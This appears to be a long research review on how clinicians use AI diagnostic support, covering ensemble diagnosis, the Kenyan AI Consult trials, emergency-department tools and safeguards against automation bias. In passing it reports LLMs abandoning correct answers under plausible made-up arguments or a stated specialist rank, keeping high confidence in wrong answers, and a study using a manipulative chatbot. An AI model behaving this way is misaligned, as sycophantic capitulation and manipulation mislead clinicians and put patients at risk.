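The clot scores highest, although only one of the three ranked it first, because the other two made different mistakes. If the group were instead five LLMs that all ranked pneumonia first and the clot second, pneumonia would get 5 points and the clot 2.5, and adding more LLMs with the same list would never change the order.

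If five LLMs are each right in 70% of cases but all fail on the same ones, their majority answer is also right in 70% of cases. If three sources are each right in only 65% of cases but their errors are unrelated, their majority answer is right in 72%.

LLMs fail on some of the same cases, but not all, so combining them helps, though less with each one added. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a single LLM had the right diagnosis among its top five in 59.0% of cases on average, compared with 75.3% for groups of three and 78.0% for groups of four.

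Zöller and colleagues found that physicians were less likely than another LLM to give the same wrong answer as an LLM, so they add more variety to a group. An individual physician listed the right diagnosis in about half of all cases, and in 30% to 38% of the cases that a given LLM had missed. Adding one of the two best LLMs to a group of physicians improved the group's accuracy more than adding another physician did.

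Residents, who were 59% of the physicians, were about as accurate as fully trained doctors, and the computer gave all physicians the same weight. But the editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value, so the results may not show what experience adds with ordinary patients. The LLMs are also several generations old, and newer ones might gain less from a physician's answer.

Combining answers that people formed separately is quite different from having them discuss a case around a screen. If physician A saw the LLM's list first, switched to pneumonia and moved the clot to second place, pneumonia would beat the clot by 2 points to 1.5, but A's answer would no longer be separate from the LLM's. In the German operating room, the nurse's and doctor's opinions weren't separate either, because both looked at one screen that already showed a suspected diagnosis in the middle.

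However, conversation lets members of a bedside team share information that others may not have, whereas everyone in the vignette study had the same information. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking a second physician only when the first disagrees with the LLMs or has little confidence. This could keep opinions separate without consulting a whole group about every patient, but they didn't test it in a clinic.

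### What clinicians and data scientists would share with AI

Bienefeld and colleagues (2024) studied which intensive care tasks to share with AI. They interviewed 61 clinicians (25 physicians and 36 nurses) and ran a Delphi survey of 19 data scientists. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

| Task | Role for AI that most data scientists thought feasible | Data scientists who thought AI should be used |
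|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | Works alone, people fix problems | 92% |
| Documenting care | Could work alone, people make it more reliable | 100% |
| Analyzing medical data | Could work alone, people make it more reliable | 92% |
| Prescribing treatment | Helps, but always needs a person | 92% |
| Diagnosis | Helps, but always needs a person | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | Little or none | 0% |

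These percentages may be unreliable. The paper reports 19 data scientists and no dropouts, but it counts one expert as 9.1% and two as 18.2%, which would be correct for a group of 11.

Clinicians largely agreed about five of the tasks. On monitoring, they wanted AI reliable enough that they wouldn't have to watch it. One nurse explained that they would otherwise be doing the job twice.

The data scientists were split almost evenly on whether to use AI for diagnosis. Those against it mentioned bias and lack of transparency, and some thought it would take away the core of a doctor's work. All the clinicians wanted AI to help with diagnosis, provided they kept the final decision, and none said they feared losing status. They worried more that AI would treat every patient the same way. However, the clinicians may have been reluctant to mention status because they were interviewed face to face,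 while the data scientists answered anonymously.

The condition that clinicians keep the final decision also doesn't specify which clinician decides. Bienefeld and colleagues mostly report results for physicians and nurses together, but a nurse could support that condition and still have no say when the physician accepts the AI's diagnosis.

### Challenging an AI like a colleague

In *The AI Colleague*, Yuh, Cho and Lee (2026) propose giving every team member a say over AI advice by borrowing the two-challenge rule from TeamSTEPPS, a US program that trains health care teams. Under this rule, anyone with a safety concern must voice it at least twice, and must take it further if nobody acknowledges it. Yuh and colleagues want questioning an AI's output to become as routine as questioning a senior colleague's plan.

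In one example, an alert at 2 a.m. flags probable sepsis in a patient recovering from surgery. The nurse finds the patient sleeping comfortably, and the resident examines the patient and is inclined to dismiss the alert. Following the unit's policy, the nurse asks the resident to give a reason for the record. The nurse is questioning a decision to reject the AI's advice, so this kind of rule could also reduce under-reliance on AI.

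A nurse who doubts a sepsis alert has to challenge whoever plans to act on it, so rank matters here too. When Festor and colleagues had a nurse object to doctors' decisions in the Imperial College simulation, only two of 38 doctors changed their answer. Taking the concern to someone else may therefore matter more than repeating it.

A chatbot can respond to a challenge, but it may give up a correct answer, as GPT-4o did in the staged arguments about diagnoses. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLMs on 308 exam-style questions. Plausible but made-up arguments led the models to abandon about 30% of their correct answers.

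The stated rank of the person disagreeing also affected the models' answers. When someone gave a different answer from its own, GPT-4o switched to that answer 12.8% of the time if the person was described as a specialist, but only 2.0% of the time if described as a medical student. Reasons mattered more than rank, since GPT-4o corrected 58% of its mistakes when a student gave the right answer with a valid explanation, compared with 36% when a specialist gave the answer alone. Team members who question a chatbot would do better to give their reasons and leave out their job titles.

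Nobody seems to have tested the two-challenge rule for AI in a clinical team. Yuh and colleagues present it as a proposal and suggest trying their approach first with sepsis teams or cancer case conferences.

The closest experiment to this question is in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026). In it, 96 physicians diagnosed ten written cases and then saw GPT-5.2's answers. Physicians who were reminded who was responsible whenever their diagnosis differed from the AI's had a final accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for those who got no message about responsibility. Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made almost no difference (59.6%).

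Physicians who got the reminder changed their diagnoses more often. So did physicians told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers, but that group's accuracy was only 49.6%. The groups started out about equally accurate, so the messages seem to have affected which diagnoses the physicians changed as well as how many. But all of the physicians worked alone, so none had to challenge a superior.

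## What has happened when these tools were used with real patients?

Doctors in an experiment know they are supposed to look at the AI's advice. On an ordinary working day, they have a queue of patients, they know things about each one that nobody has typed in, and they can ignore the screen. Some of the most detailed evidence from these working conditions comes from a chain of clinics in Kenya.

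### From a button to a background check

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. In 2024 Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic records. Pressing it sent the notes on the current visit to GPT-4, which returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians mainly used it when a case was unclear and might not when the case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will underuse any tool they have to ask for advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that use also varied by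 clinic, from about 41% of consultations at one to 81% at another by September 2024.

Penda therefore rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes a field, such as the history or the diagnosis, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell means there is optional advice, and a red alert pops up and stays until the clinician acknowledges it.

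Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about missing details in the history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts.

A weakness of this second-opinion workflow is that the AI reads the clinician's diagnosis before commenting on it. Lopez and colleagues found that a clinician's mistaken input easily swayed GPT-4o, so AI Consult may approve some wrong diagnoses because the clinician has already written them down.

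### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025 Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared patient visits to these clinicians with visits to the other half, 39,849 visits in total. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had AI, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

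During the seven-week main study period, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and treatment errors were 13% less common. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Combined with the 16% reduction, this implies that about 35% of visits had a diagnostic error without AI and 29% with it.

The physicians were judging notes, though, and clinicians with AI wrote longer ones, at about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. If an alert prompts a clinician to add how long the fever has lasted, the same diagnosis looks better supported. Some of the 16% may therefore reflect better writing. Two raters judging the same visit also agreed only weakly on whether it contained a diagnostic error, at 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement would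 normally hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

AI Consult had little effect until Penda started coaching clinicians to use it. The software also ran silently for clinicians without access, which let Penda count the alerts they would have seen. At first, both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% in the group with access and stayed at about 40% in the other.

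Diagnostic errors followed the same pattern. They were 6% less common with AI in the first month, a difference that could easily be chance, and 16% less common afterwards. The clinicians without AI didn't get this coaching, so the 16% is the effect of the software and the coaching together. Penda also made the software faster during the first month. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

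Among clinicians with AI, the share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. They could also have been learning to write notes that don't trigger red alerts, and the alert counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

The physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where AI Consult's last comment on the diagnosis was green, compared with 35.3% for yellow and 46.2% for red. The colors are informative, but a clinician who stopped reconsidering the diagnosis after a green tick would miss many errors.

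### The randomized trial

Four days after that study ended, a trial designed to measure patients' health began at Penda's clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group the clinician was in.

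Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The notes again looked better with AI. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a recorded diagnosis got a higher rating for appropriateness were 1.74 times as high with AI as without it. An odds ratio of 1.74 means the share of appropriate diagnoses rose by less than 74%. If 60% were appropriate without AI, for example, about 72% would be appropriate with it.

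Results for particular diseases were less encouraging. Clinicians with AI newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed for it, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without AI. The two groups diagnosed malnutrition in children about equally often. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the estimates are imprecise. Still, if AI Consult had made clinicians much better at finding disease, one might expect the improvement to show in these conditions.

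The trial could have missed a benefit for two reasons. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, whereas coaching had been important in the earlier study. The two studies also ran back to back in the same clinics, so some clinicians in the group without AI had probably just spent weeks using the tool. If they had learned from it, they may have kept some of its benefit when working without it.

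### How AI can look worse overall and better in each clinic

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds ratio favors AI. This can happen when the two groups have different shares of high-risk patients. Here is an invented example with two clinics.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
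| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

Patients do better with AI in both clinics. The overall failure rate is higher with AI only because most of the AI patients went to the clinic where failure is more common. The adjustment removes that distortion by, roughly, comparing patients within each clinic.

The trial had this kind of imbalance because it randomized clinicians rather than clinics, and the clinicians with AI happened to see far more patients at some sites. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the non-AI group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the non-AI group. If clinics like Zimmerman had more treatment failures for reasons unrelated to AI, that would explain why the two figures disagree.

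The adjusted figure is the better estimate for that reason, but it isn't firm, because the 16 clinics had only 196 failures among them, or about 12 each. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored AI, but their model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so the estimates would tend to agree anyway.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. They rated about 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and didn't follow it in 23.2%. The reviewers considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

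That last figure covers all the decisions, including those to follow the advice. Even if all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully were unjustified, the other 521 unjustified decisions must be among the 805 cases where the clinician did not fully follow it. So the reviewers judged at least about 65% of those departures from the advice to be unjustified.

By the same reasoning, at least 289 of the 573 decisions to take only part of the advice, or about half, were unjustified. That is how many remain if all 195 decisions to follow the advice and all 232 decisions to reject it were unjustified too. Taking part of the advice in these clinics often meant leaving out something the reviewers thought the patient needed, whereas in the written sepsis cases, physicians who chose a plan near the AI's often did better than the AI itself.

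Reviewers who work from notes can judge a clinician too harshly for skipping a test that the clinician knew the patient couldn't afford. Clinicians in Korom and colleagues' study complained about suggestions of drugs that weren't available locally, and about red alerts for giving an injection to a patient who couldn't keep tablets down. Even allowing for such cases, the main problem in this review was that clinicians relied too little on the AI's suggestions.

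### Emergency departments

SHAKED, an AI system at Rambam, a hospital in Haifa, Israel, combines several LLMs. It reads a patient's history and test results, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and helps doctors decide who needs a scan first. AFORAM's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), from a group that supports the hospital, describes a young woman who seemed to be having a stroke. SHAKED flagged her complicated dental work from two weeks earlier, and a specialist then diagnosed acute gum inflammation. The case shows how software can change the list of possible diagnoses by supplying a fact. However, a supporters' group has little reason to collect cases where the software was wrong or nobody looked at its output.

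A study in *Nature Medicine* followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the AI tool SHAKED. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate. But the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.077).

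Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Within each shift, the odds that a doctor opened the software also fell by 28% for every hour worked. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the declining use to fatigue. Fatigue could explain the decline within a shift, although crowding later in the day could too. It explains the decline over the four weeks less well, since doctors start each shift rested. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients the tool was useful for. They were more likely to use it for radiology consultations, which fits the idea that they had learned where it was useful.

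The developers have made larger claims. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) quotes them as saying that SHAKED cut the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. Time to admission isn't the same as total length of stay, so both accounts can be right. But the study had a comparison unit, and its estimate for consultations was less than half the developers' figure.

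In a Swiss trial, by contrast, staff made sure that doctors used the tool. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, tested Isabel Pro, a diagnosis generator, in four emergency departments that alternated between periods with and without it. The 1,204 patients had abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness, all of which have many possible causes.

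During the Isabel periods, a resident examined the patient, typed in the important findings and received a list of diagnoses to consider before ordering further tests. Study nurses reminded the residents at least twice if necessary. The outcome was a warning sign of poor diagnosis within 14 days, meaning a changed diagnosis, unscheduled care, an unexpected move to intensive care or death. It occurred in 18% of patients both with and without Isabel. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96 (confidence interval 0.71 to 1.3).

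So getting doctors to look at a list isn't enough to produce a visible benefit. In Kostopoulou and colleagues' experiment, the early list that helped British GPs always contained the correct diagnosis, and the cases were designed to mislead. By contrast, many of the Swiss patients probably had illnesses the resident would have recognized anyway. A senior doctor also discussed every case with the resident before the patient left, with or without Isabel, and may have caught some of the same mistakes.

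The outcome was also a rough measure of diagnostic quality. Senior doctors reviewed a sample of full records for Hautz and colleagues and found a missed opportunity to make the diagnosis in 54% of patients with a warning sign and 4% of patients without one. Nearly half of the warning signs therefore had some other cause. If Isabel had prevented a quarter of the missed opportunities behind the other warning signs, the overall rate of warning signs would have fallen only from about 18% to 16%, but the trial was designed to detect a fall of 5 percentage points.

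AI seems to have helped more with triage, where a nurse decides how urgently each patient needs care. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarizes an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues. With the AI tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. But a nurse can correctly prioritize a breathless patient without anyone knowing that she has a clot, so these results don't show whether the tool improved diagnosis.

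### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts also have to get the attention of busy staff, which is difficult when the model is weak. For the sepsis model that had an area under the curve of 0.63 in an outside check, a threshold low enough to catch half of the patients with sepsis would also flag about a third of the others, if its scores follow ordinary bell curves. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of them with sepsis, staff would get 25 correct alerts and about 300 false ones. With about 12 out of 13 alerts wrong, nurses would have good reason to pay less attention to them.

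The way a hospital measures success can also hide mistakes. A hospital might check whether patients get antibiotics sooner after an alert, since delay can be fatal in sepsis. But if the alert fires for the 71-year-old woman with the clot and she gets antibiotics within the hour, she counts as a success. Only a later review of her final diagnosis would show that the alert had reinforced a mistake.

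Glauser reports in *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department* that the use of AI for clinical decisions in emergency medicine is patchy, with individual doctors choosing their own approaches. Hospitals are difficult to compare when they have no common practice.

### Why better decisions may not show up in patients' health

Even a worthwhile improvement in diagnosis can have a tiny effect on the outcomes a trial measures. Korom and colleagues' figures imply about 55 fewer diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 such errors led to a treatment failure within two weeks, AI Consult would prevent about three failures per 1,000 patients. The interval in Agweyu and colleagues' trial runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to 1 more, so their data are consistent with a benefit of that size.

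The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it was far too small to confirm a fall from 2.0% to 1.7%. That would take around 100,000 patients under similar assumptions. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, with 31 among the patients analyzed.

Trials in intensive care would need fewer patients, because bad outcomes are much more common there. Before allowing for differences between clinicians, a trial needs about 900 patients in each group to detect a one-quarter reduction in deaths if 20% of patients die, compared with about 11,000 to detect the same relative reduction in a bad outcome that affects 2%. The experiments with intensive care doctors described earlier used mannequins and written cases, so they can't show whether the tools change patient outcomes.

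Most people who visit a primary care clinic also get better whatever the diagnosis. The Kenyan trial excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilization, and 98% of the patients had no treatment failure. Mistaking one viral infection for another usually doesn't affect the patient's outcome. Missing high blood pressure matters a great deal, but a resulting stroke could be ten years away, and the researchers followed up by phone for only two weeks.

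Patients' own reports may even be misleading. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call. Korom and colleagues also found that patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients probably wanted a medicine and sought it elsewhere when the clinician correctly refused. If AI Consult leads clinicians to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics, more patients could seek care elsewhere even though prescribing has improved.

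It's also possible that clinicians' decisions improved less than their notes did, so there was less benefit for patients to feel. Clinicians showed no clear change in how often they found high blood pressure or malnutrition, which is consistent with that explanation.

Finally, AI advice can help patients only if clinicians act on it. Two of the safety reports in the 2025 study concerned deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse. AI Consult raised several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but it was running silently and the clinician had no access to it. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. AI Consult recommended oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, but red alerts didn't always appear that early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

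## Which safeguards make clinicians rely on AI advice more selectively?

Clinicians in the Kenyan clinics often ignored good advice, while doctors often followed bad advice in experiments with planted errors. A general warning about AI can make clinicians follow less bad advice but also ignore more good advice, so a better safeguard would help them tell the two apart. Researchers have tried explaining the advice, attaching warnings to it, making clinicians think before they use it, and hiding it when it is doubtful.

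### Heatmaps

An explanation of an AI's diagnosis should give the clinician something to check. A doctor who can see that an AI diagnosed pneumonia based on a patient's bones can disregard the diagnosis. US regulators have asked developers to make their models' logic visible partly for this reason.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, before LLMs were common in medicine. The clinicians read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. They assessed two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate AI and three with a deliberately biased AI. One biased model gave a high probability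 of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a colored overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the AI.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with AI, in percentage points.

| | AI prediction only | AI prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

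With the biased AI, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have offset less than two thirds of the drop in performance the biased AI caused.

Some of the heatmaps should have been easy to reject. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmap for the age-based model highlighted bone instead of lung, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour explains that a clinician has to understand what a heatmap shows before it can help. Even a heatmap in the right place is weak evidence for a diagnosis. For the 71-year-old woman with the undiagnosed clot, it would cover the shadow on her lung, where a doctor would expect to see pneumonia.

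Heatmaps also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added. Intensive care doctors in the Imperial College simulation looked at the explanations barely more when the advice was dangerous than when it was safe.

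### Reasons in words

An LLM can explain its advice in sentences, which a doctor might find easier to check. In a 2026 experiment, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 short cases with scans (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). One group worked alone, and the others got GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

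| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | Ranked list of five, with reasons | One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first choice correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone, percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Radiologists' answer matched GPT-4's when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists' answer matched GPT-4's when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

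The ranges cover cases where the explanation itself was right or wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch an LLM's errors. The bottom row supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw little or no explanation followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped mostly by getting radiologists to accept correct answers. GPT-4 also gave more correct answers in that format. The format's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant in an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format.

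The ranked list did worst, even though doctors are taught to think in differential diagnoses. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the correct diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five conditions can look complete, so doctors stop looking for others. The lists that helped British GPs, by contrast, weren't ranked.

Other evidence suggests that written explanations make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed 69.9% of correct AI advice without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, but this second difference could be due to chance. Expertise may help. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments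 by Xu and colleagues on skin disease in which explanations increased automation bias among members of the public, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

### Citations

Doctors in focus groups said they trusted OpenEvidence partly because it cites sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined how citations affect doctors' decisions. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer from an LLM tool called CORA and passages it had cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

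Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, and in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did.

A citation can seem to support a wrong answer because it covers the right subject. If an LLM recommends a new antibiotic for the breathless woman and cites a real guideline on treating pneumonia that isn't improving, the guideline is relevant but gives no reason to think she has pneumonia. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should indicate whether a source establishes the answer or only covers the same topic.

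The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

### A traffic light

Clinicians may need a warning because they rarely notice on their own that an AI has become unreliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, the researchers made a diagnostic AI less reliable as the experiment went on. Only 6 of 48 participants reported noticing, three who saw the AI's advice before answering and three who saw it after. Participants who answered before seeing the advice also became less confident in those first answers, although the answers hadn't got worse.

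An earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues showed that 20 hours of AI training didn't fully protect doctors from bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they tested a warning. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could choose to look at ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of these. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation.

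According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) each produce a confidence percentage for the recommendation, and the software averages the three. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it is at or above that level but below 100%, and green if it is 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 90%. Confidence ratings of 95%, 80% and 50% average 75%, which is below 90%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 99% make it orange, as do three ratings of 92%. Because orange covers everything from ordinary confidence to near certainty, red is the most important signal.

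Physicians with the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the effect could be large or too small to matter much. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases would have risen by about 15 points. The warning may also have made physicians doubt good advice and score lower on the cases with sound recommendations, which the average would not show.

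The trial can't show which part of the warning worked, because the same physicians got both the accuracy figure and the traffic light. The figure is the same for every case, so it can make physicians more or less cautious in general, but only the traffic light can identify a bad recommendation. Testing them separately would take four groups: one with only the figure, one with only the light, one with both and one with neither.

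The light would fail if the three models made the same mistake. If each model misses one flawed recommendation in five, and does so independently of the others, all three will miss the same one less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20% if they always miss the same ones. All three could easily make the same mistake with the breathless woman if nobody has recorded her swollen calf, since they would be using the same incomplete notes.

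The light would probably work less well in practice than it did in this test, because the errors were inserted. ChatGPT hadn't made them itself, so GPT-5.1 had a reasonable chance of noticing them. On a ward, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own reasoning, and its rating makes up a third of the average.

### Making clinicians think first

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think for themselves before they accept advice. The software might require a doctor to give a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, name an alternative diagnosis or write down why the AI could be wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) took the idea from medicine and applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. In their experiment with 199 people, three such designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

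The main drawback of these safeguards is that people dislike them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. The title of *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on measures against anchoring, suggests that time is another obstacle in clinics. An extra minute for each of 30 patients would add half an hour to a doctor's day.

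Having to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion can also make people rely on the AI more later. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some participants had to write their own response before seeing the AI's. They found this too much work and relied on the AI more once they no longer had to do it. The researchers recommend requiring the step only when the AI isn't highly confident. Answering first can also lead people to rely on the AI too little. The veterinary radiologists who did so changed fewer than 1% of their readings after seeing the AI's.

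A simple warning may work as well as a demanding one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings on 150 members of the public who were talking to a manipulative chatbot. Without a warning, they followed 71.7% of its recommendations. A well-timed warning that they could dismiss reduced this to 53.7%. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either figure. The participants were making choices such as which hotel to book, so doctors may respond differently.

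The evidence from medicine is discouraging so far. A 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues found that forcing strategies did not reduce bias in diagnosis. Réa-Neto and Vieira recommend a lighter version for intensive care, in which the team pauses briefly when a patient deteriorates or a treatment fails. The team asks whether the diagnosis still explains the patient's course, whether anything new contradicts it, and whether a dangerous alternative needs to be ruled out now. However, Réa-Neto and Vieira say that no controlled trial has yet shown that such pauses improve diagnosis.

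### Showing how sure the AI is

Displaying the AI's confidence could let clinicians decide when to defer to it. This works only if the AI is usually right when its confidence is high, which is often not true of an LLM's own confidence estimates. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* found that misleading hints in the prompt made LLMs much less accurate, but their stated confidence stayed high. When the hints seemed to come from an authority, stated confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

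Models built to predict one condition can give better-tested probabilities. *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model* describes 20 emergency physicians who estimated the chance that patients had bacteria in their blood before and after seeing a model's estimate. Their area under the curve rose from 0.64 to 0.70, compared with 0.77 for the model alone. All of them saw the probability, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plain yes or no would have helped as much. In the CheXpert experiment, radiologists did worse when the AI gave an intermediate probability.

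### Withholding doubtful advice

Software could hide doubtful advice if clinicians misuse it. Whether that helps depends on how many mistakes the advice would have corrected and how many it would have caused.

The table uses Chanda and colleagues' figures to estimate roughly what would have happened if CORA had hidden every answer that the physician thought no citation supported. It covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

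| | No supporting citation | At least one supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician corrected a mistake | 17 of 50 | 93 of 121 |
| CORA wrong: physician gave up a correct answer | 2 of 25 | 15 of 23 |

Hiding the unsupported answers would have prevented 2 errors and lost 17 corrections, so it would be worthwhile only if causing an error were more than eight times as bad as failing to correct one. It would have prevented few errors because the physicians already distrusted these answers. Most of the harm came from answers that looked well supported, which this filter would still show. A real system would also have to assess the citations itself before the physician saw them.

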